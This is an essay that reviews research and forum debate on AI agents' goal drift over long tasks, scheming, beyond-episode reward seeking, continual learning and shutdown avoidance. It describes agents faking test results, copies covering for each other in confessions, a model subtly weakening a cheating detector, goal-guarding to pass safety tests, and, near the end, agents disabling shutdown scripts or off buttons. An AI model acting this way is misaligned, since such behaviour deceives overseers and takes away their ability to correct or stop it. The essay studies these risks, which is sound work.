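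A critic replies that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from pursuing the wrong goal. This seems right to me for networks that were only copying steps. The same critic notes that incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein still considers the relationship with task length extremely robust, and he trusts measured trends like this one more than thought experiments as a guide to much more capable systems.

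### Steady aims behind varied errors

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This claim goes further than the data support, because an agent with a steady aim can act differently every time. For example, the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep its access to a server might hide a password in one run and create a spare account in the next, and fail at both.

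Sohl-Dickstein thinks a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the experiment measures that outcome. But the method needs tasks with a known right answer, and a model hiding its aims could pass the coding tests and answer the multiple-choice questions correctly.

The measure also combines failures with different causes and remedies. One critic distinguishes three: an agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, it may never look up a fact it needed, or it may have all the necessary information in context and still choose badly. To test for the first, an experimenter could repeat the instruction just before the bad decision and see whether the agent then gets it right. The critic expects lost instructions to explain most of the incoherence in long runs, but offers no data.

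One of the study's authors has since said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, and treats the consistency of errors within a single transcript as a separate question. Experiments that follow one conversation or run come closer to answering that question.

### Conversations that reveal a task gradually

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models do well and had a simulated user reveal them a piece at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the gradual version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and summarising, with ten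 simulations of each.

When the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored on average 39 per cent lower than when they received it all at once. The rewording accounted for little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95 per cent of their original score.

Scores fell much less in the best runs than in typical ones. A model's 90th-percentile score fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they did it much less reliably. They tended to answer before they had enough information and then to rely on that answer. For example, a model that calculates an answer of three hours before it learns about the melting may keep building on that figure, although the right answer is five.

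GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the full instruction at once and 59.1 when given it gradually. Repeating all the earlier facts at every turn raised the lower score to 65.3, and a single recap at the end raised it to 76.6. Good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points when the model's sampling randomness was set to zero.

Training that scored each reply separately might explain why models answer too early, because a clarifying question helps only in a later turn. This is a guess, since Laban and Hayashi did not study training. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason at length before replying, but they lost about as much performance as the others, so practice at long replies apparently does not carry over to long conversations.

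### How earlier errors affect later steps

Small differences in reliability matter enormously over a long run. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. The length at which its success rate falls to s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how many steps an agent can complete at a given overall success rate, assuming that its probability of getting each step right, p, stays constant. For a success rate of 50 per cent, the formula gives 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. The paper then tests whether p stays constant.

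The task requires almost no thought. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5 per cent per step. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, even though the researchers counted a step as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

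To find out why models become less accurate over long runs, Sinha and colleagues gave them a record of earlier turns containing a chosen proportion of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after an error-free history, so context length alone was no longer much of a problem for them. But their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, and making models larger did not remove this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Pretraining could well produce it, since a model that has learned to continue documents the way they began will tend to follow wrong totals with more wrong totals.

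Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, meaning that their earlier errors did not make new ones more likely, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Only this explanation would be evidence that training makes a model steadier. Alternatively, the models may have ignored the past because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced the effect in models that did not reason first, which supports the second explanation.

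Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could complete in one reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six without reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it. The study leaves out much of what makes real work hard, such as choosing a plan or deciding between several acceptable actions.

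### Goal drift

An agent can add correctly for a hundred turns and still end up pursuing a goal it was not given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and each stock serves only one of these goals. News stories and emails then push the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. For example, a pension trustee might complain that the fund's green policy is costing retirees money.

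The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those of a copy that faced no pressure. If the copy put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that served the assigned goal and the pressured agent put in 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A prompt that told them to pursue only the assigned goal removed most of the drift.

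A harder version required the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of low emissions, then notice that it had made enough money and switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

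To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. This caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Drift increased when they filled the phase with examples of the agent answering in meaningless random text. They conclude that agents tend to repeat the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, much as Sinha and colleagues' models repeated their errors. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

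Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. With the clearer prompt and 30 steps of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then let the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already led astray. In a separate test, they had a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change:

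| Model | Under pressure for 30 steps | After taking over a drifting fund | After the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No drift | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No drift | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No drift | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal |
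| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal |

All four models look equally steady in the first test. Qwen3-235B's other results suggest that it was following its history more than its instructions, which is visible only when the two conflict. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept the old goal after the prompt was rewritten. Menon and colleagues cannot tell whether such models overlooked the new prompt or gave more weight to their earlier actions.

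Some apparent drift came from poor execution. After a long switching task, several models correctly named their new goal and spent new money on it, but did not sell their old stocks. GPT-5-mini consistently held to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already owned. In these cases, the agent seems to have had the right goal but misjudged what the goal required.

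### Runs of days and millions of tokens

These trading runs are short compared with the work that agents now do. On Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap*, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. These meltdowns are not clearly linked to the context window filling up, so a larger memory may not prevent them.

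*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* warns that compaction can silently erase an agent's constraints as well as facts about its work. It also describes an agent that reproduced a published reinforcement-learning result over ten days, asking a human for help about two dozen times. The run is encouraging evidence of persistence, but people had many chances to correct the agent, and one success doesn't show how often such runs fail.

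*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that one drift score can hide at least two problems. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts, as when a summary leaves out the instruction to cut emissions. In binding drift, the goal is still there but the agent loses track of what it refers to. For example, an agent managing a fund might remember to avoid the worst polluter but confuse two companies with similar names. Putting the goal back into the context would fix the missing instruction but not the confusion between companies.

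Drift is hard to catch as it happens because each step can look reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may not carry out its plan, and that a check at the end may come after the agent has wasted most of its effort. It proposes a second agent, trained by reinforcement learning to watch the first and correct it along the way. If this works, the pair could stay on task longer than the first agent alone, and a test of the pair would overstate how steady the first agent is.

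Tests have not kept up with the length of agents' runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard measure of drift and cites tests in which agents with high overall success recovered poorly after a user changed the objective. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses proposals to divide a long objective into parts that are easier to align and to train agents to review their own course. It finds no benchmark in the work it covers that measures whether either method preserves an objective over hours or days.

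### Persistence on a task and aims shared across tasks

Longer training episodes should make agents better at staying on a task, because an agent that wanders off loses the reward. Results so far fit this expectation. Recent models resist pressure that still sways GPT-4o mini, and Qwen3's reasoning models continue correctly even when their history is full of errors. But none of these studies varied episode length, as Shen and colleagues did with their web agents, so other differences between the models may explain the results.

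A model that keeps its goal perfectly throughout a run may still have different aims in unrelated tasks. The trading agent gets its goal from the prompt, and Arike and colleagues list the absence of goals acquired in training as a limitation of their study. The same model could run one fund for profit and another for low emissions, resist all pressure in both, and score zero drift each time, even though its aims depended entirely on the prompt.

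A model with a lasting aim of its own could get a worse drift score than the obedient model. For example, a model that always favours low emissions might score 0 when its job is to cut emissions and 0.4 when its job is to make money. Its average drift of 0.2 would make it look less consistent, even though its preference never changed.

All four models in Arike and colleagues' tests drifted further from the goal of profit than from the goal of low emissions, which is a gap of this kind. It could come from a shared preference for low emissions or from more persuasive messages in one version of the test, and the researchers could not tell which. By contrast, most of the recent models in Menon and colleagues' hospital simulation followed an instruction to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, even though critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. Any strong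 concern for the sick that these models may have had in other settings did not override the prompt here.

An experimenter could test whether a model has the same aims across unrelated jobs by hiding the same choice in each. The model might choose between two equally profitable companies as a fund manager, between two equally fast data centres as a programmer, and between a train and a flight of equal price and speed as a travel agent. One option in each pair would produce lower emissions, but the instructions would not mention this. Each job would start with an empty context and could finish within a few turns. If a model trained on long episodes favoured either the lower-emission or the higher-emission option in all three jobs more often than a copy trained on short episodes, the longer training would have affected more than its persistence.

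## Whether longer episodes produce lasting goals

Whether long training episodes give a model goals that outlast them is still mostly a matter of argument. An agent that gets past forty obstacles to finish an online shop's payment system acts as though it wants the system finished, but it may stop pursuing that goal when the next job begins. Safety researchers worry more about beyond-episode goals, which concern consequences later than any that affected the model's training.

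### Soares's argument about wanting

Nate Soares argued in 2023, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, that skill at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same property. He saw it as more or less one fact that the language models of the time were bad at large engineering projects and showed few signs of desire. He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense that makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

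Long tasks call for an agent to keep pursuing the same outcome through setbacks, because nobody can plan for every surprise in advance. Soares gives the example of a biologist choosing experiments, where each result affects what to try next. With 20 experiments and three possible results for each, a complete plan would need about 3.5 billion branches. It is far easier to keep reasoning as the results come in, but that reasoning has to stay aimed at the same outcome. An agent that chose a new target after every setback would rarely reach its first one. Soares concludes that an AI that succeeded at long tasks without showing more wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise.

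He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that an agent might not end up wanting what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, but they wanted food, warmth and admiration, and their descendants invented birth control. Likewise, an agent trained to finish coding jobs might come to pursue a mix of things that usually went with finishing them, such as passing tests and clearing warnings.

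### Wants that a prompt can change

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that this kind of wanting is not what makes AI dangerous. Suppose a model plans a shop's deliveries, and does equally well whether the prompt asks for the lowest cost or the fastest delivery. If it overcomes every obstacle in both runs, it meets Soares's definition in each. But the shop's owner can change the model's goal by changing the prompt, and arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do this. In the discussion of Soares's post, Christiano calls the step from one sense of wanting to the other a sleight of hand. A defender of Soares replies that the definition of wanting should not include loss of control, and that how far people can see and control an AI's wants is a separate question.

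Another commenter distinguishes "being able to pursue goals" from "having a goal". A person can work towards almost any goal for a while without devoting their life to it. On this view, a model could treat goal pursuit as a routine to use when a task needs it. A chess program already behaves similarly. It plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

Christiano expects more powerful systems to want things in a more worrying sense. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it. Whether it does depends more on how varied its training is and how capable it is than on how long its tasks are. So a model trained only on short tasks could come to want these things if the tasks were varied enough.

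In the same discussion, the commenter also objects that the long-term direction may come from outside the AI. Suppose a company has a six-month goal for an AI, and a reviewer scores each hour of its work by how useful it looks for that goal. The AI may learn to do what reviewers think is useful, while the company's procedures keep the project on course. People can also write software that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards a distant result, even if the model does not have that result as a goal. The commenter concedes that this reassurance would fail if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from software that people designed. This concession matters more now than it did in 2023, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents on long tasks.

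Some participants tried to settle the dispute with predictions. One gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. Soares's critics expected such an AI to remain as much of a tool as GPT-4, and another participant pointed out that nobody had said how to measure that. Both sides could accept that a well-reviewed novel shows a model can keep a plot together for 300 pages, so such a novel would not settle their dispute.

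### Minds, tasks and single runs

The forum writer 1a3orn doubts that making AI more capable will make it more coherent, in the sense of always acting for the same purposes. One reason is that working on one leaves less time for the other. A person who wants to get more done might earn money, befriend powerful people and study useful subjects, whereas becoming more coherent might mean going for a long walk to think about what they have really wanted over the years. A mind with limited computing power has a similar choice between learning about the world and sorting out its own motives. 1a3orn also notes that people and language models both pick up many habits before they can examine any of them, which makes the habits hard to untangle later.

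Another forum writer, Thane Ruthenis, answers that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than from minds. For example, replacing a shop's payment system takes hundreds of actions, and together they have to leave the shop working. The longer and more varied a job is, the more closely anything that completes it will resemble an agent with that job as its goal. Ruthenis adds that AI companies are trying to build such systems because they are eager to raise their scores on METR's time-horizon measure.

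1a3orn basically agrees, and had already suggested that a single run might become coherent even if the model's weights did not. But Ruthenis also thinks that a highly capable mind will tend to become coherent, because the parts of it with long-term goals will restrain the short-sighted parts and bargain with one another. 1a3orn disagrees, arguing that data and environment usually shape a mind more than its present parts do. The environment may strengthen the short-sighted parts, or other parts may unite against an ambitious one. 1a3orn's position looks stronger for ordinary training of language models, because a heuristic can influence the next update only through the model's actions, and the developers decide which actions earn a reward.

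If 1a3orn is right that only the process within one rollout is coherent, the payment agent's aim would vanish with the record of its run, so a plan that needed several runs would usually fail. Suppose an aim of hiding faults in the shop's code arises independently in 30 per cent of runs, and the faults stay hidden only if five successive runs all have this aim. The chance that all five have it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. That chance would be 100 per cent if training had fixed the aim in the weights so that it appeared in every run.

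This is reassuring about schemes that span many conversations, but less so about a single run lasting weeks. 1a3orn expects an agent that runs many times longer than it did in training to be more likely to wander from its goal, although it might also become incoherent. A commenter worries more about competence than coherence, because a very effective agent could do enormous damage pursuing a goal it would later have dropped.

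Separate rollouts can also share a habit without sharing a plan. One participant in the exchange recalls that early agentic reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seemed to like completing tasks, and that this was a trait of the models rather than of particular runs. If a thousand coding agents had such a habit, many of them might fake a test result when the real fix was too hard. Their developers would then face the same misconduct in many runs at once, even though no agent had a goal that depended on what the others achieved.

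### Long but bounded episodes

Carlsmith discusses episode length in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models will do well in training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes training on long episodes from training on short episodes that developers design to produce long-term goals.

His example of a long episode lasts a calendar month, so training punishes the agent for ignoring consequences within that month. But training cannot punish an agent for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. It penalises an agent that gives up reward this month to improve those galaxies, though an agent that games its training, by deliberately earning reward to serve some other end, avoids this penalty. This is equally true of five-minute and month-long episodes, so a longer episode adds no direct pressure towards a beyond-episode goal. An agent whose goals end with a month-long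 episode can still be dangerous. If it wanted only reward, it would have a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month.

Carlsmith next suggests that fairly long episodes make a model at least somewhat more likely to develop a goal that extends beyond the episode, which he calls an intuition. His most concrete reason is that a model probably cannot become a long-term schemer just by acquiring a new goal. It would also need habits of attention, beliefs about how events unfold over months, and practice in reasoning about them, and a model trained on long episodes will already have more of these. He considers this plausible, but he calls it especially speculative that such a model would also think more about what happens after the episode.

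His "very hazy" intuition is that a model that cares about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes. He does not know how to justify this. Simplicity might be one reason, since a goal with no time limit is simpler than a goal with one, but it is unclear whether "five minutes" is a simpler limit than "a month".

### Goals that never had a time limit

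A model could also acquire a beyond-episode goal because nothing in training limited the goal to a particular time. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve each mathematics problem. It might learn the goal of getting the problem solved, which need not expire after five minutes. Training would penalise this goal if it led the model to spend its time writing a letter urging humanity to solve the problem within the next century, but would have nothing to correct if the model worked on the problem. This could happen at any episode length, so it gives no reason to regard short episodes as safe.

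Models may measure time in actions rather than hours. An assistant might learn to finish each job within 100 clicks because training never allowed it more. If a user in deployment left it waiting for a week between clicks, the same budget would cover months. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about how models measure time makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because keeping a goal within the episode requires a limit in calendar time.

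Reflection is another possible source of lasting goals. Training a model to collect gold coins might leave it with an unorganized mix of attractions to coins and to ways of getting them. If it later reflected on these attractions, it might adopt the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith compares this with people who adopt very long-term goals after studying moral philosophy, but he doubts that the comparison is a good guide to AI. Many people never examine their goals this way, and some who do still choose to live for the near future.

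Gradient descent might extend a goal into the future because doing so makes the model game its training and score better. This would require a series of tiny changes to the weights, each of which raised the reward. Carlsmith considers a man who mainly wants to see his family, and finds it hard to imagine a tiny change to the man's brain that would make him devote himself to the distant future. But Carlsmith does not rule out such a series, since people have had similar doubts about whether an eye could evolve in small steps.

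Developers can try to remove lasting goals by giving the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and then training it not to choose the later coins. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this as long as the model does not understand that it is in training. A model that does understand could take the coins now so that its long-term goal survives.

### Short episodes aimed at distant results

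In the other case, a company wants an AI to maximise profit over a year but cannot wait for thousands of year-long episodes, so it can score short episodes on forecasts of long-run profit. These forecasts do not lengthen the incentivized episode, so a model that came to care about next year's profit would have a beyond-episode goal.

This step follows from the definition, but whether such training works is an open question. The model might instead learn to impress the people who make the forecasts, a goal that ends with the episode. Carlsmith describes success as a kind of deliberate misgeneralisation, since developers reward one thing in the hope that the model will care about another. If the training succeeded, the model might have little to gain from gaming it. Similarly, an employee whose manager judges long-term value well and is hard to fool may get the best reviews by working for the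 company's future without thinking about the manager.

Carlsmith still thinks this training carries a risk of scheming, for two reasons he considers plausible. First, it trains the model to think about the future, limited only by how far ahead the evaluators look. Second, the evaluators may be unable to tell similar goals apart. For instance, they might see that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to other people, whereas a reward based on the actual results after three years could reflect that harm. They might also try to give the model a goal constrained by honesty but have no way to check whether they succeeded.

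Carlsmith thinks that long episodes and short episodes with long-term evaluation both make the beyond-episode goals behind scheming more likely. His case is stronger for short episodes with long-term evaluation, because there the developers are trying to create a distant goal, whereas with long episodes such a goal would be a side effect.

### Reward on one episode or on many

A model might also come to care about reward itself. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong distinguishes such models by how far their concern for reward extends. An on-episode reward seeker wants a high score on the current episode, the score that will strengthen or weaken its present actions. A beyond-episode reward seeker wants high scores for some larger self, such as every copy that runs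 on the same weights. Redwood Research describes a narrower motive than either, the desire for high reinforcement of each individual action.

According to the analysis, beyond-episode reward seekers are much more dangerous than models that seek reward only within an episode. Copies with a common goal could work together, and they would have a reason to hide misconduct that might lead their developers to withdraw them. A model could also develop the wider goal before the narrower one, because much of the text that models learn from refers to an AI by its model name, as though it were one individual. Character training may strengthen that impression. The analysis includes one piece of evidence, described as weak. Researchers deliberately built a model to cheat on tasks, then asked it to write a prompt for a cheating detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector subtly, although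 nobody was going to apply the detector to that episode.

Training penalises goals that extend beyond the episode when episodes affect one another. In a method called confessions, a model performs a task and then, in a separate episode, earns a reward for honestly describing what it did. An on-episode reward seeker that cheated on the task has an incentive to admit it, because its current score depends only on the confession. A beyond-episode seeker might stay silent to keep developers from closing the loophole, and so score lower. A similar conflict arises when several copies of a model work on one program and developers score each copy on its own part. A copy gets no credit for the effort it puts into helping another. These cases resemble Krueger and colleagues' dilemma, in which plain policy gradients taught agents not to make sacrifices for the next round.

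If developers scored the copies jointly on the whole program, a copy that helped another would raise its own reward, so training would no longer penalise caring about other copies. Merging their separate jobs into one longer episode would also remove this penalty. This is one way a longer episode could favour broad goals without directly rewarding concern for anything beyond its end.

Training in isolated episodes does not remove a goal that extends beyond the episode. Suppose a model gives a point of later reward w times the weight of a point now. It will give up c points in this episode to gain b points in later ones whenever wb is greater than c. If its actions cannot affect later episodes, b is always zero, so w never changes its behaviour. If the best trade available in training is instead 10 later points for 1 point now, training will discourage any w above 0.1. A model with w = 0.05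 will not make that trade and will keep its goal, but it would give up 1 point in deployment to gain 100 later points.

Good behaviour in training is hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues distinguish settings with no incentive for a behaviour from settings where a short-sighted algorithm hides the incentive from the learner. They add that a learner may fail to act on an incentive it could have learned, because of limited ability or chance. If a coding agent never does anything to benefit later runs, it may have no interest in them, or it may never have had a useful opportunity. According to the LessWrong analysis, current training on tasks with automatically checked answers seems to put little pressure on reward seeking beyond the episode, although this will probably change as developers train more agents together.

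More interaction would not necessarily remove the wider goal, because a model could learn to hide it. In what the analysis calls goal-guarding, the model gives up some beyond-episode reward for now so that training does not change its goal. Training might more easily narrow the goal instead, since the two kinds of reward seeker differ mainly in whose reward they seek. Beyond-episode reward is also unusually tempting during training. A model with the goal of filling the universe with paperclips has no way to do so in a coding exercise, but a model that seeks reward for its other copies can cover for one of them in its next confession, and training will penalise that. However, a model that guards its goal is more likely to pass safety tests, because its goal gives it a reason to reach deployment.

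The authors tentatively divide near-future reward seekers as follows:

| Type of reward seeker | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Seeks reward on the current episode only | 55% |
| Seeks reward beyond the episode and guards its goal | 25% |
| Seeks reward beyond the episode and does not guard its goal | 20% |

These percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies. The authors expect near-future models to be poor at guarding their goals, and they think a model's idea of itself is easy to change. They note that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with that single conversation. The percentages also apply only if the model is a reward seeker. Someone who gave that a one-in-three chance would put the overall chance of a beyond-episode reward seeker at 15 per cent, not 45.

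### Evidence from ablations

1a3orn thinks that the behaviour of current models is evidence against their having lasting goals. A model that liked completing tasks in a strategic sense would look for more of them, persuade users to provide them, or try to get into situations where tasks were plentiful. 1a3orn sees models doing none of this. With a few exceptions, such as Claude 3 Opus, they seem to want only to carry out the instruction in front of them. 1a3orn expects this to continue because it makes models useful to the people who pay for them.

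A participant who helped run two sets of experiments, one on o3 and one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disagrees. The experiments included ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a set-up at a time to see which parts a behaviour depends on. The participant says that neither obedience to instructions nor confusion was enough to explain the models' behaviour, and that the explanation had to include preferences about what happens after the episode. The participant also mentions further runs in which models gave up reward within the episode.

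This kind of evidence is stronger than a transcript in which a model merely mentions the future. If a model still protects a later outcome after researchers delete the instruction that seemed to call for it, obedience to that instruction cannot fully explain the behavior. But the preference might be specific to the situation the researchers set up, and be absent when the same model plans a holiday or repairs a website. 1a3orn's observation has the opposite weakness, since a model may do nothing to obtain more tasks because it has no way to obtain them. The ablations are evidence about whether these models have preferences that extend beyond the episode, but they don't establish whether long episodes produced those preferences.

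Reward-seeking is hard to classify even in a model that reasons openly about its grader. Researchers examined a version of o3 from after its capabilities-focused training but before its main alignment training. Some readers concluded that the model cared only about reward on the current episode, but one of the researchers thinks nobody can tell whether it did. During honesty tests, the model often reasoned at length about what the testers wanted it to believe they wanted, and this reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

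A critic argues that a model with a long-term goal would not have exploited the obvious loopholes that this one did, because getting caught would put the goal at risk. The researcher replies that developers rarely retrain a model heavily after catching it in such a test, so the model might have risked little. But the researcher doubts that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it was not good enough at long tasks.

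### Memory that outlasts the task

Much of this dispute assumes that a model starts each job with nothing retained from the last one. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes long-horizon execution, in which an agent works for hours or days on one objective and then stops, from persistent operation, in which information from one task carries over and affects later activity. The longer training episodes used since 2024 mainly prepare agents for long-horizon execution, while persistent operation depends on what an agent keeps after it finishes a task.

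*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights, context, stored memories, tools or the software that runs it. Coding agents already do a simple version of this by keeping notes in files for later sessions, but current models are very weak continual learners. Stored memory has become a leading way to carry information between sessions, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). Continually updating the weights takes a lot of compute, can erase general abilities, and offers no reliable way to undo mistakes.

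A shared memory could make a temporary aim last. In the earlier example, an aim that arose independently in 30 per cent of runs had a 0.24 per cent chance of appearing in five runs in a row. Suppose instead that a first run with the aim leaves a note that raises the chance of the aim to 90 per cent in each of the next four runs. The chance that all five share the aim is then 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 20 per cent, even though the weights have not changed.

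One participant in the 1a3orn exchange describes doing something similar to control a bad habit. They know that browsing Twitter in bed at midnight will seem sensible at the time, so they leave their phone outside the bedroom. This works because what they do in the evening changes the situation they face at midnight. A model could do the same only if its conversations shared a memory.

1a3orn sees no real need to join an AI's separate contexts into one long-lived agent, but would become at least slightly more pessimistic if developers did. The participant who cited the ablations expects continual learning much sooner than five years from now, because AI companies are openly working on it, and sees this as a main source of the disagreement with 1a3orn. Their argument about what models want therefore depends partly on forecasts of what developers will build.

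*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways an agent's goals could change after release. Developers choose the tasks in ordinary training, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever its job rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an AI in a similar job might too. Many jobs also last for weeks, so learning from them could increase the pressure on the agent to reason about distant consequences.

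Reflection would also matter more. A model that notices a conflict between helping a user and avoiding harm may decide that one of them always comes first. Without memory, that conclusion disappears when the conversation ends, but a continual learner could save it and apply it everywhere. In the worst case the post describes, an agent picks up a bad goal that is active only in certain contexts, turns it into a goal that extends beyond the episode by reflecting on it, and passes it to other copies through a shared memory.

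Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that goals of gaining long-term influence would spread especially well in this way, because they motivate an agent to pass them on. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that deployment favours such goals more than training does. The commenter sees no clear structural difference between training and deployment if a system keeps or deletes memories in distinct rounds, according to the rewards they lead to.

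How the system selects an agent's memories could also change how far ahead it rewards the agent for looking. Suppose a coding agent writes a note on Monday, and the system keeps it only if Tuesday's and Wednesday's jobs go well. What the agent does on Monday then affects how it behaves later, even if each job is a separate training episode. The system will keep notes that help with later jobs, but also notes that merely lead later agents to rate the notes highly.

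If an agent's memory is readable text, researchers can test where an aim comes from by running the agent on the same jobs with and without its notes. If the aim disappears without the notes, it was mainly stored in them, and developers could remove it by deleting a file. If the agent has been updating its weights, there may be no file to delete, and developers would have to compare the agent with a copy saved before deployment.

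## What longer episodes do to an agent's acceptance of being stopped

An agent that cares only about its current task can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because being stopped may keep it from getting the reward for that task. Longer episodes can strengthen this reason without giving the agent a goal that lasts beyond the task.

### The cost of a stop

Suppose an agent always finishes its job unless an operator stops it, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening at each step. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it finishes and 0 if it is stopped. The chance of losing the reward over n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 per cent for 10 steps, 47 per cent for 64 and 99.3 per cent for 500.

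Suppose the agent can disable the shutdown script at the start for a penalty of 0.2 points. Doing so lowers its expected reward in a 10-step job, but raises it from 0.53 to 0.8 in a 64-step job and from less than 0.01 to 0.8 in a 500-step job.

Training could turn a few accidental cases of disabling the script into a habit. If the agent disables it in 1 per cent of attempts, about 905 of 1,000 ten-step attempts succeed, and only 10 of those involve disabling it. About 17 of 1,000 attempts at the 500-step job succeed, 10 of them because the agent disabled the script. Policy gradients would then strengthen the disabling along with everything else the successful runs had in common.

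*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learns to disable its off button when operators use it during training. The robot walks out of its way to disable the button, then returns to its work. Even with this detour, it earns a total reward of 9,945, slightly below the maximum without interruptions.

Training rewards an agent for avoiding stops only if stops occur in training, the agent can influence them, and the score counts them as failures. If training never includes a stop, it can't directly teach the agent to avoid one, although the agent may later treat a stop like other obstacles it has learned to get around. An agent can influence stops through sabotage, but also by finishing in fewer steps, which lowers its risk of being stopped. Episode length affects this incentive only if longer runs are stopped more often. If operators halted one run in ten regardless of length,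 preventing the stop would be worth the same 0.1 in every job.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how operators could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the outdoor job's average reward to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

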